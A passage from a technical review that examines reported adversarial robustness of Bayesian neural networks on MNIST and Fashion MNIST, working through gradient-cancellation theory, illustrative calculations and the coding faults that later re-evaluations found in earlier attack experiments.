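In the sine example, the large gradient barely helps the attacker, because the prediction is never further than $a$ from the truth. The opposite case is more dangerous. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.999 has a tiny loss gradient because its output is saturated, but its score may still change steeply with the input. Feng and colleagues use corrected attacks to test saturation as a rival explanation for the small gradients in the published experiments.

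### Accuracy as a sign of convergence

Accuracy and robustness might also be correlated because good inference causes both. If HMC has explored the posterior well, the BNN should predict well and its orthogonal gradients should cancel.

High test accuracy is not specific to Bayesian networks, because ordinary training also produces it. In Feng and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a convolutional network trained with HMC reached 99.26% test accuracy, and a point-estimate network of the same design reached 99.34%. Their PGD attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$ reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 0.57%.

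Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that accuracy has no bearing on the orthogonal gradient of a single network in their setting. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights start as independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The training data lie on a linear subspace, and $\ell$ is the number of dimensions orthogonal to it. Gradient descent never changes the orthogonal part of the first-layer weights, since no training image has a component there. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for an input on the subspace, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ the length of the orthogonal gradient is at least

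$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

For 784 inputs, 700 orthogonal dimensions and half the units active, this is 0.47. Neither the training loss nor the number of training images appears in the formula. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights reduces the gradient, as in the two-weight model.

A large gradient alone does not guarantee that a small perturbation changes the class. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perturbation changes the class, but only when the number of orthogonal dimensions $\ell$ is at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $d$ is the number of inputs. With $d = 784$ and $\ell = 700$, this condition allows at most three hidden units.

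Their result also implies that cancellation isn't unique to Bayesian inference. In an ensemble of ordinary networks with different random starting weights, the frozen orthogonal parts are independent and average towards zero. Carbone and colleagues also thought the posterior was probably not the only ensemble with this property.

### How many sampled networks does the cancellation need?

The theorem is about the average over the whole posterior, but a real BNN averages a finite number of samples, so some orthogonal gradient remains. The following illustrative calculation, which is not a published experiment, shows how much this can matter when there are many inputs.

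Suppose a linear model has 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and 700 of them are zero in all the data. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/784, or a standard deviation of 1/28. The weights on those 700 inputs keep their prior distribution however well or badly the model fits, as do the weights on the always-black MNIST pixels that Izmailov and colleagues examined.

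If a BNN averages $n$ independent samples, the average weight on each dead input has a standard deviation of $1/(28\sqrt n)$. The attacker raises the dead inputs with positive average weights by $\epsilon$ and lowers the others by $\epsilon$, so all 700 changes push the output the same way. The mean size of a Gaussian variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation, so the expected shift is

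$$\epsilon \times 700 \times \frac{0.80}{28\sqrt n} \approx \frac{20\,\epsilon}{\sqrt n}$$

| Samples averaged | Shift at ε = 0.1 | Shift at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Suppose the two classes have target values of +1 and −1, so a shift of more than 1 turns a correct output into a wrong one. The attack succeeds against averages of up to three samples at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and up to 35 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. With more samples it is not enough on its own, but it adds to whatever the attacker achieves through the other 84 inputs. These limits are the same for a model with perfect accuracy and one at chance accuracy, because no image in the data activates these weights.

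A random choice of signs would typically shift the output of a single sample by 0.09. The attack is about 21 times as effective because it gives 700 small contributions the same sign. The shift from the attack grows with the square root of the number of inputs if the share of dead inputs stays the same and the prior variance is still one over the number of inputs. An image with four times as many pixels would then need four times as many posterior samples for the same protection.

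Two assumptions make the attack look stronger than it would be on real images. A dead pixel is already black, so an attacker who must keep to valid pixel values can only brighten it. Brightening helps the attack only where the weight has the right sign, which is true of about half the weights, so the shift is halved. MNIST also has far fewer than 700 pixels that are black in every image. 700 is closer to the number of directions in which the images vary little. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, hold 90% of the variance of MNIST, and 153 hold 95%.

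The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the exact samples behind the prediction. This is realistic for HMC if the user stores a fixed set of networks and the attacker obtains it. With variational inference or Monte Carlo dropout, the user can draw new samples for every prediction with little computation. The attacker's signs are then unrelated to the new weights, and the expected shift through the dead inputs is zero for any number of samples. An attacker who uses only 10 of 100 stored networks causes an intermediate expected shift of 0.06 at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

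Däubener and Fischer analyse fresh samples for stochastic networks in general. They conclude that an attack becomes stronger as the attacker averages more samples, but that the number of samples used for the prediction does not affect robustness. They also link greater robustness to higher gradient variance and a shorter average gradient. The dead inputs are the extreme case, with a large variance and an average of zero.

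Successive HMC samples are usually correlated, and correlated samples cancel less. If the dead weights in successive samples have a correlation of 0.9, 250 samples are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The shift at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is then 0.55 instead of 0.13, and accuracy would not reveal the increase.

### Inputs that vary a little

In real data, the images vary only slightly in many directions, so these directions are neither clearly along the manifold nor clearly off it. For them, the amount of data matters, and more posterior samples do not help.

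A change to the same illustrative model shows this. Let the 700 inputs now vary independently around zero, with a typical size of 0.11, and let them have no influence on the true output. The training set has 60,000 examples, and the observed outputs contain noise of variance 1. For one such input, write $z_i$ for its value in example $i$ and $e_i$ for the noise. If the other weights are known, the posterior mean of its weight is

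$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i z_i e_i}{\sum_i z_i^2 + 784}$$

The 784 in the denominator comes from the prior, which pulls the weight towards zero. The sum of squares is also about 784, so the data and the prior have equal influence. The true weight is zero, but the noise gives $\hat w$ a standard deviation of 1/56, half that of the prior. This error is part of the posterior mean, so averaging more posterior samples does not remove it.

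| Training examples | Typical effect on an unattacked prediction | Shift under attack at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 600,000 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

With 60,000 examples, these weights change an ordinary prediction by about 0.05, which would hardly affect test accuracy. The effect is this small because an ordinary example would almost never have all 700 inputs aligned with the weights. The attack aligns all 700 changes with the weights and shifts the prediction by 1.0, enough to bring a correct output of 1 down to zero, while changing each input by no more than its typical size.

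The attack is strongest at intermediate amounts of data. With 6,000 examples the prior keeps the weights near zero, and with 600,000 the data keep them there. Reducing the noise standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers the shift for 60,000 examples to 0.20, and a model trained on noise-free data would not have this weakness.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives guarantees for Bayesian linear regression that hold for a finite training set. It uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected loss on new data with high probability. The bounds cover both the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss, which is the loss after an attack. The paper also compares the ordinary posterior with a robust posterior, obtained by replacing the ordinary loss with the adversarial loss during inference. In its experiments, the robust posterior consistently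 withstood attacks better. This suggests that ordinary Bayesian inference can be made more robust even in a model simple enough for the ordinary posterior to have an exact formula.

### Two experiments with more data or wider networks

Carbone and colleagues used the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class, to test the effect of data and width. They trained BNNs by HMC with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training points and 32, 128, 256 or 512 hidden units, and used 250 posterior samples. They computed both components of the average loss gradient at 100 test points, and the components shrank as the numbers of hidden units and training points increased.

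This agrees with the theorem, but other mechanisms could also explain it. Carbone and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss without splitting it into parallel and orthogonal parts. That gradient also shrinks when a network becomes more confident in correct answers, and the plot contains no point-estimate networks for comparison. If the points contain added noise, as is common with this dataset, they fill an area of the plane, so there is no orthogonal direction in which the gradient could cancel.

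The experiment also included only models with a test accuracy above 80%. It therefore cannot show how the gradient behaves at low accuracy, and it may overstate or understate the effect of width and data if the excluded models were mostly small. Even the smallest training set was dense, with about 70 points per dimension, which is far from the conditions of MNIST, where data are sparse relative to the dimension.

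Bortolussi and colleagues' regression on the line $x_1 = x_2$ does separate the two parts of the gradient. It also measures the gradient of the prediction, which confidence cannot hide. The largest orthogonal gradients among the 70 test points matter more to an attacker than the averages, and they are also more regular:

| Hidden units | HMC, σ = 0.4 | HMC, σ = 0.25 | HMC, σ = 0.1 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
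| 16 | 0.112 | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.806 |
| 64 | 0.084 | 0.105 | 0.127 | 0.668 |
| 512 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.249 |

All of these networks had an expected loss below 0.02, yet the largest orthogonal gradients of the SGD networks were seven to eight times those of the HMC networks with $\sigma = 0.4$. This is evidence against using accuracy to measure how far the orthogonal gradient has cancelled.

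A smaller assumed noise $\sigma$ forces the networks to follow the data more closely. At every width it also went with a larger maximum, so if anything, a closer fit went with less protection here. Bortolussi and colleagues explain that a smaller $\sigma$ reduces the posterior's variance. In the infinite-width GP, the orthogonal gradient is zero on the line for both values of $\sigma$ they plotted, but $\sigma$ has a large effect off the line.

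From 16 to 512 units, the maximum fell at about the same rate for both methods, by a factor of 3.1 for HMC with $\sigma = 0.4$ and by 3.2 for SGD, although the SGD networks started from a higher level. The paper suggests that SGD networks also benefit from the infinite-width limit but approach it much more slowly, and these maxima do not show a slower approach.

In this example, the gradients parallel to the line matter more than the orthogonal ones. They shouldn't vanish, because the target itself slopes along the line. For the SGD network with 16 units, changing both inputs by 0.1 to move perpendicular to the line changes the output by about 0.06 on average, while changing both by 0.1 along the line changes it by about 0.22. Even when the orthogonal gradient isn't cancelled, it is a minor weakness here because there is only one orthogonal direction, whereas the 784-input model has 700.

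### What theory establishes about finite width

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved the result that extends the cancellation from Gaussian processes to wide BNNs. They did not consider input gradients or give a convergence rate in the theorem used here. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, include gradients and give a rate for fully connected networks of fixed depth. At any finite set of inputs, the joint posterior distribution of the outputs and their gradients approaches the Gaussian-process limit at a rate of one over the width. The result requires a bounded, continuous likelihood and a condition that excludes degenerate cases.

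Their distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The cancellation theorem is about an average, and a small total variation distance does not guarantee that the averages of an unbounded quantity are close. Suppose a gradient follows the limiting distribution with probability $1 - 1/n$ and equals $n$ with probability $1/n$. The total variation distance from the limit is at most $1/n$, but the average is off by about 1. Nothing suggests that real posteriors behave like this, but ruling it out takes a further argument.

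The constant in front of $1/n$ may also be very large. If the distributions of outputs under the two priors differ by $\delta$ and the likelihood is at most 1, the general bound on the difference between the posteriors is $2\delta/Z$, where $Z$ is the average likelihood under the limiting prior. With 100 images and ten classes, a prior that gave every correct label a probability of one tenth would have $Z = 10^{-100}$. For a network of realistic width trained on 60,000 images, this bound is too loose to be useful, although the actual difference may be small.

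*High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) bounds the derivatives of a finite network without taking the infinite-width limit. The network's weights are random, which corresponds to the prior, not to the posterior after training. The paper also cites Hanin's work on corrections of order 1/width as evidence that depth and width have to be analysed together. A width that brings a shallow network close to its infinite-width limit may not be enough for a deep one.

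For mean-field variational inference, extra width can even move the approximation away from the posterior that the theorem requires. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) shows that, with Gaussian noise and under certain conditions on the activation function, the network's predictions converge to those of the prior as the width goes to infinity. The best approximation must score at least as well on the variational objective as the prior does, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior cannot exceed its gain in fit. That gain has an upper limit that does not grow with the width, so in a wider network the same bound on the total divergence covers more weights.

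The prior's mean prediction is the same for every input, so its gradient is zero both along the manifold and off it. No attack can change this prediction, but it doesn't use the training data. For this method, a gradient that shrinks with width could therefore come from a worse fit instead of the cancellation in the theorem, and one has to check accuracy as well as the gradient to distinguish the two.

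## What did the experiments that reported robustness measure?

The evidence that real BNNs resist attacks comes mainly from experiments on MNIST and Fashion MNIST that two overlapping teams published in 2020 and 2022. They measured how the average loss gradient changes with the number of posterior samples, how many images survive an attack, and whether, across many networks, the more accurate ones are also more robust. Feng and colleagues later found errors in this line of work, so the numbers below are the teams' reported results and may not reflect how robust their networks were.

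### Smaller gradients with more samples

For each dataset, Carbone and colleagues trained one BNN with HMC and one with VI on all 60,000 training images. The HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 500 posterior samples, and the VI network had three hidden layers. According to Carbone's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks’ Predictions under Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the team tuned the settings for each method and kept the architecture with the highest test accuracy.

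For 1,000 test images, the team averaged the loss gradients over increasing numbers of sampled networks and plotted all 784,000 components. The gradients of single networks were far from zero. With 100 samples, the averaged components were close to zero, and they shrank faster with HMC than with VI. Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the measurement on 250 test images and found the same pattern.

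Some of this shrinkage comes from averaging alone. The random part of an average of $n$ independent numbers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the true average is. Suppose, for illustration, that one component of the gradient has a posterior average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across sampled networks.

| Samples averaged | Typical size of the component | Chance that its sign is right |
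|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 84% |
| 500 | 0.011 | 99% |

The component shrinks to about a tenth its original size, which would look like cancellation on a plot. But its sign becomes more reliable, and FGSM uses only the sign, so the attack can get stronger even as the gradient shrinks.

The measurement also doesn't separate the gradient's component orthogonal to the data manifold from the parallel one, since nobody knows the exact manifold of real images. Carbone and colleagues recognised that small gradients alone do not prove robustness, so they also attacked the networks.

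### Attacks that did less damage than random noise

For their 2020 attacks, Carbone and colleagues used smaller networks with one hidden layer, which had 512 units for HMC and 1,024 for VI. They attacked 500 images with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and estimated each gradient from 250 posterior samples. As a control, they randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 0.1. The percentages are robust accuracies.

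| Network | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random noise did more damage than either FGSM or PGD in every row but the second. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the vanishing gradient had made both attacks ineffective.

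That explanation is incomplete. If the gradient had only lost its information, its signs would be arbitrary and FGSM should do about as much damage as random noise. But the HMC network on MNIST misclassified only 4% of the images after FGSM, compared with 15% after random noise. With 500 images, the standard error of each figure is below two percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap.

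One possible cause is rounding. If the computer rounds a gradient component to zero, its sign is also zero, and FGSM leaves that pixel unchanged, while the random control changes every pixel. If many components were zero, the attack would return nearly the original image, and the reported robust accuracy would be close to clean accuracy, which the table doesn't include. Another possible cause is that the attack followed the average of the sampled networks' loss gradients, which can raise the mean predicted probability of the right class.

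PGD also left more images correctly classified than FGSM in three of the four rows. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so a problem with the attack is a more likely explanation than a robust network.

The table has no point-estimate network for comparison. A reviewer of Carbone and colleagues' paper objected that the experiment therefore could not show that BNNs are more robust than ordinary networks. The reviewer also asked about deep ensembles, which average ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights. The published version added both for MNIST, with 1,000 test images and a BNN trained by VI:

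| Model | Test accuracy | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.7 | 21.2 | 1.5 |
| Ensemble of 100 ordinary networks | 99.4 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| BNN | 96.1 | 90.0 | 89.8 |

Carbone concludes that averaging over an ensemble does not improve robustness. But averaging ordinary networks with different starting weights should also partly cancel their orthogonal gradients, so the ensemble should have gained at least some protection if the attacks had relied on those gradients. The attacks more likely moved the images in directions in which the training images vary and all the networks had learned similar responses. The theorem's cancellation does not remove gradients in those directions, so it does not readily explain why the BNN stayed at 90%.

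### More than a thousand networks

The claim that accurate BNNs are robust rests on a larger experiment. Carbone and colleagues used HMC and VI to train more than 1,000 BNNs with different settings and SGD to train ordinary networks, then attacked them all with FGSM. For each network they plotted accuracy against the softmax difference, the largest change in any class probability, averaged over test images. Bortolussi and colleagues present the same kind of comparison over slightly wider ranges of settings.

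The results differed by method:

- Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones had smaller softmax differences, so accuracy and robustness rose together.
- Among SGD networks with high accuracy, the more accurate ones were clearly less robust.
- VI networks mostly followed the SGD pattern, though Bortolussi and colleagues describe their negative correlation as weaker.

Both teams add that the trade-off was less obvious for VI and on Fashion MNIST. Wider HMC networks also tended to be more robust, which both teams link to the infinite-width limit. The effect of width was less clear for VI. In the 2020 experiments, it appeared only on MNIST, and some wide networks had poor robustness. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that VI may have given the posterior too little spread.

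The number of networks makes the experiment look more varied than it was. Another comment from the reviewer of Carbone and colleagues was that most of the "architectures" differed only in training settings, and the published wording changed accordingly. The settings that Bortolussi and colleagues list allow these combinations:

| Method | Combinations of settings | Distinct architectures | Other settings that varied |
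|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1,215 | 27 | Number of samples, step size, steps per sample |
| VI | 1,080 | 45 | Batch size, training epochs |
| SGD | 1,200 | 60 | Learning rate, training epochs |

An architecture here is a combination of width, depth and activation function. The ranges of architectures for the SGD networks and the BNNs only partly overlap, although the paper describes them as the same. The SGD networks had up to five layers and up to 512 units per layer. The BNNs had up to three layers, and those trained with VI had up to 1,024 units per layer.

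The HMC settings matter most for interpreting the trend. The sampler's path length before each recorded sample is the step size times the number of steps. In the 2022 ranges, this length varies by a factor of 500, from 0.001 to 0.5. A sampler with very short paths may hardly move from its starting point. Its networks would then fit poorly and be too similar for much cancellation. The low-accuracy end of the HMC plot may consist partly of such failed sampling runs. The positive correlation would then mean that a BNN needs working inference to be either accurate or robust, and would be little evidence of whether accuracy predicts robustness among well-sampled BNNs.

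Width could have a similar effect. If wider HMC networks are both more accurate and more robust, accuracy and robustness will be correlated across the whole set even if they are unrelated among networks of the same width. Testing this would require comparing networks with the same width and sampler settings. The teams instead report the overall trend in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient in the text.

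### Confidence and the softmax difference

The softmax difference also depends on how confident a network is. Suppose a single network chooses between two classes, and the logit of the right class is 0.2 above the other before an attack and 0.2 below it afterwards. The probability of the right class falls from 0.55 to 0.45, a softmax difference of 0.10. Multiplying all the network's logits by ten changes none of its predictions, with or without the attack, so clean accuracy and robust accuracy stay the same. But the probability now falls from 0.88 to 0.12, a softmax difference of 0.76.

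Longer training usually makes an ordinary network more accurate and more confident. The SGD networks were trained for 5 to 25 epochs, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.05, so some of them had probably not reached high confidence. Part of their apparent trade-off may therefore reflect differences in confidence rather than vulnerability. The HMC trend is in the opposite direction, so this effect cannot have produced it and may have hidden part of it.

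The attacks also used a different $\epsilon$ for each method, chosen according to the method's average robustness. This keeps each method's points within a readable range, but the plots can't show how much more robust one method is than another. The slopes aren't comparable either, because there is little room for a trend when $\epsilon$ is so small that almost no prediction changes or so large that almost all do.

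### Was it training accuracy or test accuracy?

Neither paper specifies which accuracy the plots show, but it is almost certainly test accuracy. For their gradient measurements, Bortolussi and colleagues choose the networks with the highest test accuracy from this same collection, so they must have computed it for every network. They also measure the softmax difference on test images. The instructions for Carbone and colleagues' published code include an option to evaluate networks on test data, but no command that reproduces the comparison.

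The experiment therefore doesn't establish a link between training accuracy and robustness. A plot of robustness against training accuracy could look quite different, because networks that fit the training set perfectly would all appear at 100%, even if their test accuracy and robustness varied widely.

### Across methods, the less accurate networks were more robust

Bortolussi and colleagues also compared the three training methods at the same $\epsilon$ (0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion MNIST). Each network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, and the attacker averaged the gradients of 50 posterior samples. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which uses optimisation to search for a small change that makes the network score a wrong class above the right one. The last three columns give the percentage of test images on which the attack failed.

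| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Fashion MNIST, SGD | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

On both datasets, ranking the networks by accuracy gives the reverse of ranking them by robustness. On MNIST, the HMC network made more than five times as many errors on unattacked images as the SGD network, but it withstood PGD far more often. This is consistent with the rising trend among HMC networks, because a trend within one method can run opposite to the trend across methods. But it means that accuracy can't be used to judge which of two networks is more robust unless both come from the same method.

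This result also fits poorly with the idea that accuracy indicates how close a network is to the theorem's conditions. Bortolussi and colleagues use that idea to explain why attacks on BNNs succeeded more often on Fashion MNIST than on MNIST. They argue that accuracy was lower on Fashion MNIST, so the loss was higher and the conditions held less well. By the same reasoning, the HMC network should have been the least robust of the three on each dataset. The idea can be kept only if HMC's better approximation of the posterior outweighs its higher loss, but then the inference method predicts robustness and accuracy does not.

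The low accuracy of the HMC networks suggests another explanation for their robustness. Carbone notes that researchers regularly report over 99% on MNIST and that the best architectures reach around 95% on Fashion MNIST. A network with 91.4% accuracy may fit a simpler function that changes less from one image to the next, and such a function can be harder to attack whether or not it comes from a posterior. A fair test would compare the HMC network with an ordinary network that had a stronger weight penalty and the same accuracy.

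The attacks behaved more normally than in 2020, in that PGD now beat FGSM in every row. But the reported robustness of the BNNs had dropped, even where the attacker had a smaller $\epsilon$:

| Network | After PGD, 2020 | After PGD, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 97.0 (ε = 0.1) | 86.4 (ε = 0.1) |
| MNIST, VI | 93.8 (ε = 0.1) | 50.8 (ε = 0.1) |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 82.6 (ε = 0.1) | 63.9 (ε = 0.05) |
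| Fashion MNIST, VI | 91.6 (ε = 0.1) | 58.1 (ε = 0.05) |

Every change an attacker can make at $\epsilon = 0.05$ is also allowed at 0.1, so against a given network, a perfect attack succeeds at least as often at 0.1. The networks did differ. The 2020 VI networks, for example, were twice as wide and trained for 5 epochs instead of 15. Even so, the fall from 91.6% to 58.1% with half the perturbation means either that robustness depends heavily on such details or that the earlier attacks missed many adversarial examples.

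### An attack that only queries the network

If gradients from a BNN are misleading, an attacker can do without them. Bortolussi and colleagues tested this with ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. To find the slope for pixel $i$, the attacker makes the pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

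Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ stands for a change to pixel $i$ alone. A full gradient for an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries. Bortolussi and colleagues chose ZOO because it had worked against networks that hide their gradients.

They applied ZOO to the most accurate networks from their large comparison. It was much less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks, and HMC networks resisted it better than VI networks. The attack used the same settings as the large comparison, where $\epsilon$ differed between methods. If the more robust methods faced a larger $\epsilon$, as seems likely, the true gap is wider than the plots show.

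The result is evidence against some trivial explanations. An error in the code that computes gradients inside the network would not affect ZOO, and neither would an operation that blocks gradients but leaves the outputs informative.

ZOO is much less useful if the loss is nearly flat around the input. Suppose it uses the cross-entropy and the network gives the right class a probability very close to 1. In the usual single precision, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so with $h = 0.0001$ the smallest slope that ZOO can detect is about 0.0003. A gradient computed inside the network can be many orders of magnitude smaller and still have a meaningful sign. ZOO could therefore fail against a very confident network even if a small change to the input in the right direction would change the prediction.

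Random sampling can cause a similar failure. Suppose the BNN averages 50 fresh posterior samples for each query, and the probabilities these networks give the right class have a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two queries then has a random error of about 0.02, and dividing by $2h = 0.0002$ gives an error of about 100 in the estimated slope. The attacker can avoid this by using the same samples for both queries, if the system allows it.

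ZOO also follows an estimated gradient, so unlike a random search, it still depends on gradients. Its failure makes it less likely that a simple coding error alone caused the reported robustness, but it does not show that adversarial examples are rare.

### Similar claims from other groups

An attacker can also avoid using a BNN's gradients by preparing the attack on a different network. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) did this for image classification in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. They generated adversarial examples against a deterministic network and found that a BNN withstood them significantly better, without adversarial training.

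Testing a BNN on adversarial examples made for an ordinary network measures how well the attack transfers. An attacker who knows the BNN would attack it directly and should succeed more often. Part of the BNN's advantage in this test may also have nothing to do with Bayesian inference, because adversarial examples are usually most effective against the network they were made for. A second ordinary network, trained from another random start, would also resist some of them, so it is the right baseline.

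Pang and colleagues also report that random weights in the final classifier were enough, and that the layers that extract image features could stay deterministic. That doesn't fit the cancellation mechanism well, because in the two-weight model and the reflection argument, the protection comes from random weights attached directly to the inputs. With a fixed feature extractor, all the sampled networks respond identically to each pixel up to the final layers, so only differences between the classifiers can cancel.

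*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues, 2021) studied attackers with full knowledge of the model, which is the more demanding case. Bortolussi and colleagues cite both papers as empirical evidence that BNNs are more robust.

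## Do the reported results survive corrected attacks?

Most of the reported results do not survive corrected attacks. Feng and colleagues read the code behind the 2020 and 2022 experiments and found faults that had badly weakened the attacks. Their corrected attacks reduced the accuracy of the MNIST networks to about 2% or less. However, they attacked those networks with a larger perturbation than the one in the 2020 paper, and they did not repeat the comparison between accuracy and robustness.

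### Three faults in the attack code

According to Feng and colleagues, the code averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks instead of computing the gradient of the mean prediction's loss. In the earlier two-pixel example, averaging the gradients made the BNN more confident in the right answer.

The code also applied the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself when it computes the cross-entropy. But a BNN averages probabilities, so its output is already a set of probabilities. A second softmax makes them much more uniform. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the right class becomes $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$, and a probability of 0 becomes about 0.09 if one wrong class has all the probability. The loss then ranges only from 1.5 to 2.5, whereas the correct loss ranges from zero to infinity.

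The remaining fault was numerical. The networks had such large logits that the computed gradient was exactly zero for a large fraction of the images. To see why, write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ for its predicted probability, and $y_k$ for the label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x z_k$$

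With two classes, only the margin $m$ matters, meaning the true class's logit minus the other one. The true class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_x L = (p - 1)\, \nabla_x m$$

The factor $p - 1$ shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident:

| Margin | Exact value of p − 1 | Value in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
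| 5 | −0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| 10 | −0.000045 | −0.000045 |
| 20 | −0.000000002 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the computer rounds $p$ to exactly 1 beyond a margin of about 17.

Before that point, the small factor doesn't change the signs that FGSM and PGD follow. Somewhat beyond it, the attack may still be able to raise the wrong logit, even though the right logit's term is zero. The other class has its own term in the sum, and its tiny probability stays above zero in 32-bit arithmetic up to a margin of about 100. Past 100, every term is zero and FGSM returns the original image.

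Feng and colleagues solved this by dividing the logits by 100 while they computed the attack. A margin of 200, for example, becomes 2, and the factor becomes a usable −0.12. They then tested the resulting images on the original network, without dividing its logits. This is fair because an adversarial example counts if it fools the original network, however the attacker found it.

They corrected all the faults together, so their results don't show how much each one weakened the attacks. The double softmax probably did little by itself. For two classes, it changes the length of the gradient of the mean prediction's loss but not the sign of any component. It also offsets part of the averaging mistake, because it limits the influence of networks that already misclassify the image. In the two-pixel example, averaging the gradients of the double-softmax losses gives −0.05 for pixel A and +0.21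 for pixel B. An FGSM step then lowers the mean probability from 0.55 to 0.52. With the averaged gradients of the ordinary loss, the step raises it to 0.57, and the correct attack lowers it to 0.48. The large logits are therefore the most likely main cause, since no loss computed from the probabilities helps once the gradient is exactly zero.

### The MNIST networks after the correction

The table compares the robust accuracies that Carbone and colleagues reported in 2020 with those that Feng and colleagues obtained from the corrected attacks.

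| Network | Clean accuracy, re-evaluated | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-evaluated | PGD, reported | PGD, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| VI | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The first column gives the clean accuracy, which the 2020 results did not include next to these attacks. The HMC network classifies about 96% of unattacked images correctly, and it reportedly classified 96% to 97% correctly after the attacks. The original FGSM and PGD therefore had almost no effect on it, as one would expect if most of the gradients were zero.

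Carbone and colleagues state a perturbation size of $\epsilon = 0.1$, whereas the appendix of Feng and colleagues gives 0.3 for the corrected attack. The FGSM function in the code also defaults to 0.3. The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% therefore reflects both better attacks and a perturbation three times as large, and Feng and colleagues give no corrected figure for these networks at 0.1.

The comparison is closer on Fashion MNIST, where both teams used $\epsilon = 0.1$. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC and 91.6% for VI after PGD. Feng and colleagues trained their own networks and measured 6.73% and 5.50%. The perturbation size can't explain this gap, but the models also differed, since Feng and colleagues used convolutional networks that were more accurate.

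They also corrected the attacks on a third group's networks, without changing $\epsilon$. *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (Zhang et al., 2021) had proposed a training penalty meant to make BNNs more robust. Its code attacked one randomly sampled network instead of the mean prediction and applied the softmax twice. The PGD step size was also far larger than $\epsilon$, so each step moved pixels to the edge of the allowed range. On MNIST, the corrections changed robust accuracy as follows:

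| Perturbation size | FGSM, original code | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original code | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44.23 | 24.04 | 11.38 | 4.22 |
| 0.3 | 25.30 | 8.63 | 3.64 | 0.04 |

Here the corrections cut robust accuracy by about half or more. But PGD was already effective in the original code, so these faults did much less harm than the zero gradients in the 2020 experiments.

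### Why random noise should never beat PGD

The 2020 results already contained a warning, because random noise mostly did more damage than FGSM and PGD.

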